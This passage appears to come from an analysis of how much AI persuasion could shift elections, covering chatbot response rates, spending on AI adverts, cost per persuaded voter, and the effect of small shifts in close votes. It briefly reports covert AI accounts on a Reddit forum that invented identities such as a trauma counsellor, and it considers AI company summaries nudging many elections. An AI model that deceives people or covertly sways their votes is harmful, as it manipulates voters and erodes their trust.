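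*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) concludes that persuasion in experiments doesn't carry over to the real world. One campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its AI chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in touch with it for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved 14 points, the average among targeted voters would have shifted by only 0.24 points. The low response rate shows that r was tiny, but the chatbot could still have been very persuasive to the few who talked to it.

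Tadepalli's other evidence is that at least $187 million was spent on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet the polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This rules out a huge effect. But nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the adverts, and a four-point polling error could easily hide an effect of 0.3 points. Tadepalli doesn't check how small an effect this evidence could detect. Tadepalli also explicitly excludes an AI in control of a platform, so the conclusion doesn't apply to the third case.

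Linch falls between the two camps, rating current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. Linch's definition of persuasion includes winning attention and building relationships, which combines r and b in one score, so a system with a high b and a very low r can look mediocre. Linch also gives a reason to think experiments could understate b. On a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, covert AI accounts did better than about 98% of users, partly by inventing identities such as a trauma counsellor, which few researchers would allow in a survey experiment.

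### What a cost per voter leaves out

Chen and colleagues come closest to a full estimate, because they count the cost of reaching people as well as how much the messages persuade them. They estimate that an AI chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those prices, persuading 1% of American adults (2.6 million people) would cost $125 million to $192 million, about as much as campaigns spent on AI-generated adverts in 2026.

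An operator who could afford the campaign might still not find enough people to take part. In the researchers' first experiment, the chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by about 13 percentage points. At that rate, persuading 2.6 million people would take 20 million conversations. If only 1.7% of the people contacted replied, as in the midterm campaign, the operator would have to contact almost 1.2 billion people, more than four times the number of American adults.

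Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that traditional methods are currently much easier to scale. Others tend to quote the price without this caveat.

### When less than one point matters

Most of the central estimates are well below 1 point, but a small shift can still decide a close vote. If opinion is spread evenly across the scale, a 0.2-point shift moves 0.2% of people past the midpoint. In a referendum, that changes the margin by 0.4 percentage points, because each person who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

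Suppose the result of a referendum is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45% and 55% in favour. A switch by 0.2% of voters changes the outcome only if support would otherwise have been between 49.8% and 50%, which has a 2% chance. That is a small risk for one covert campaign on one vote, and the central estimate for placed articles is 400 times smaller.

An AI company could influence many separate votes. If its summaries caused the same small shift in 20 unrelated referendums or parliamentary elections of this kind, the chance of changing at least one result would be about one in three (1 − 0.98²⁰). This is the strongest reason to take the third case seriously even at its central estimate.

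A campaign with a small average effect nationally can also have a large effect in one region. If all of its readers live in a region with 2% of the population, a national shift of 0.1 points is a shift of 5 points there, which could decide who represents the region in parliament. An estimate for that election should calculate r using the region's population.

Shifts this small are almost impossible to prove afterwards. Detecting a change of 0.2 points would take two polls of 125,000 people each, 25 times as many as for a 1-point change. After a very close result, the losing side could blame automated commentary, and nobody could tell from the polls whether it was right.
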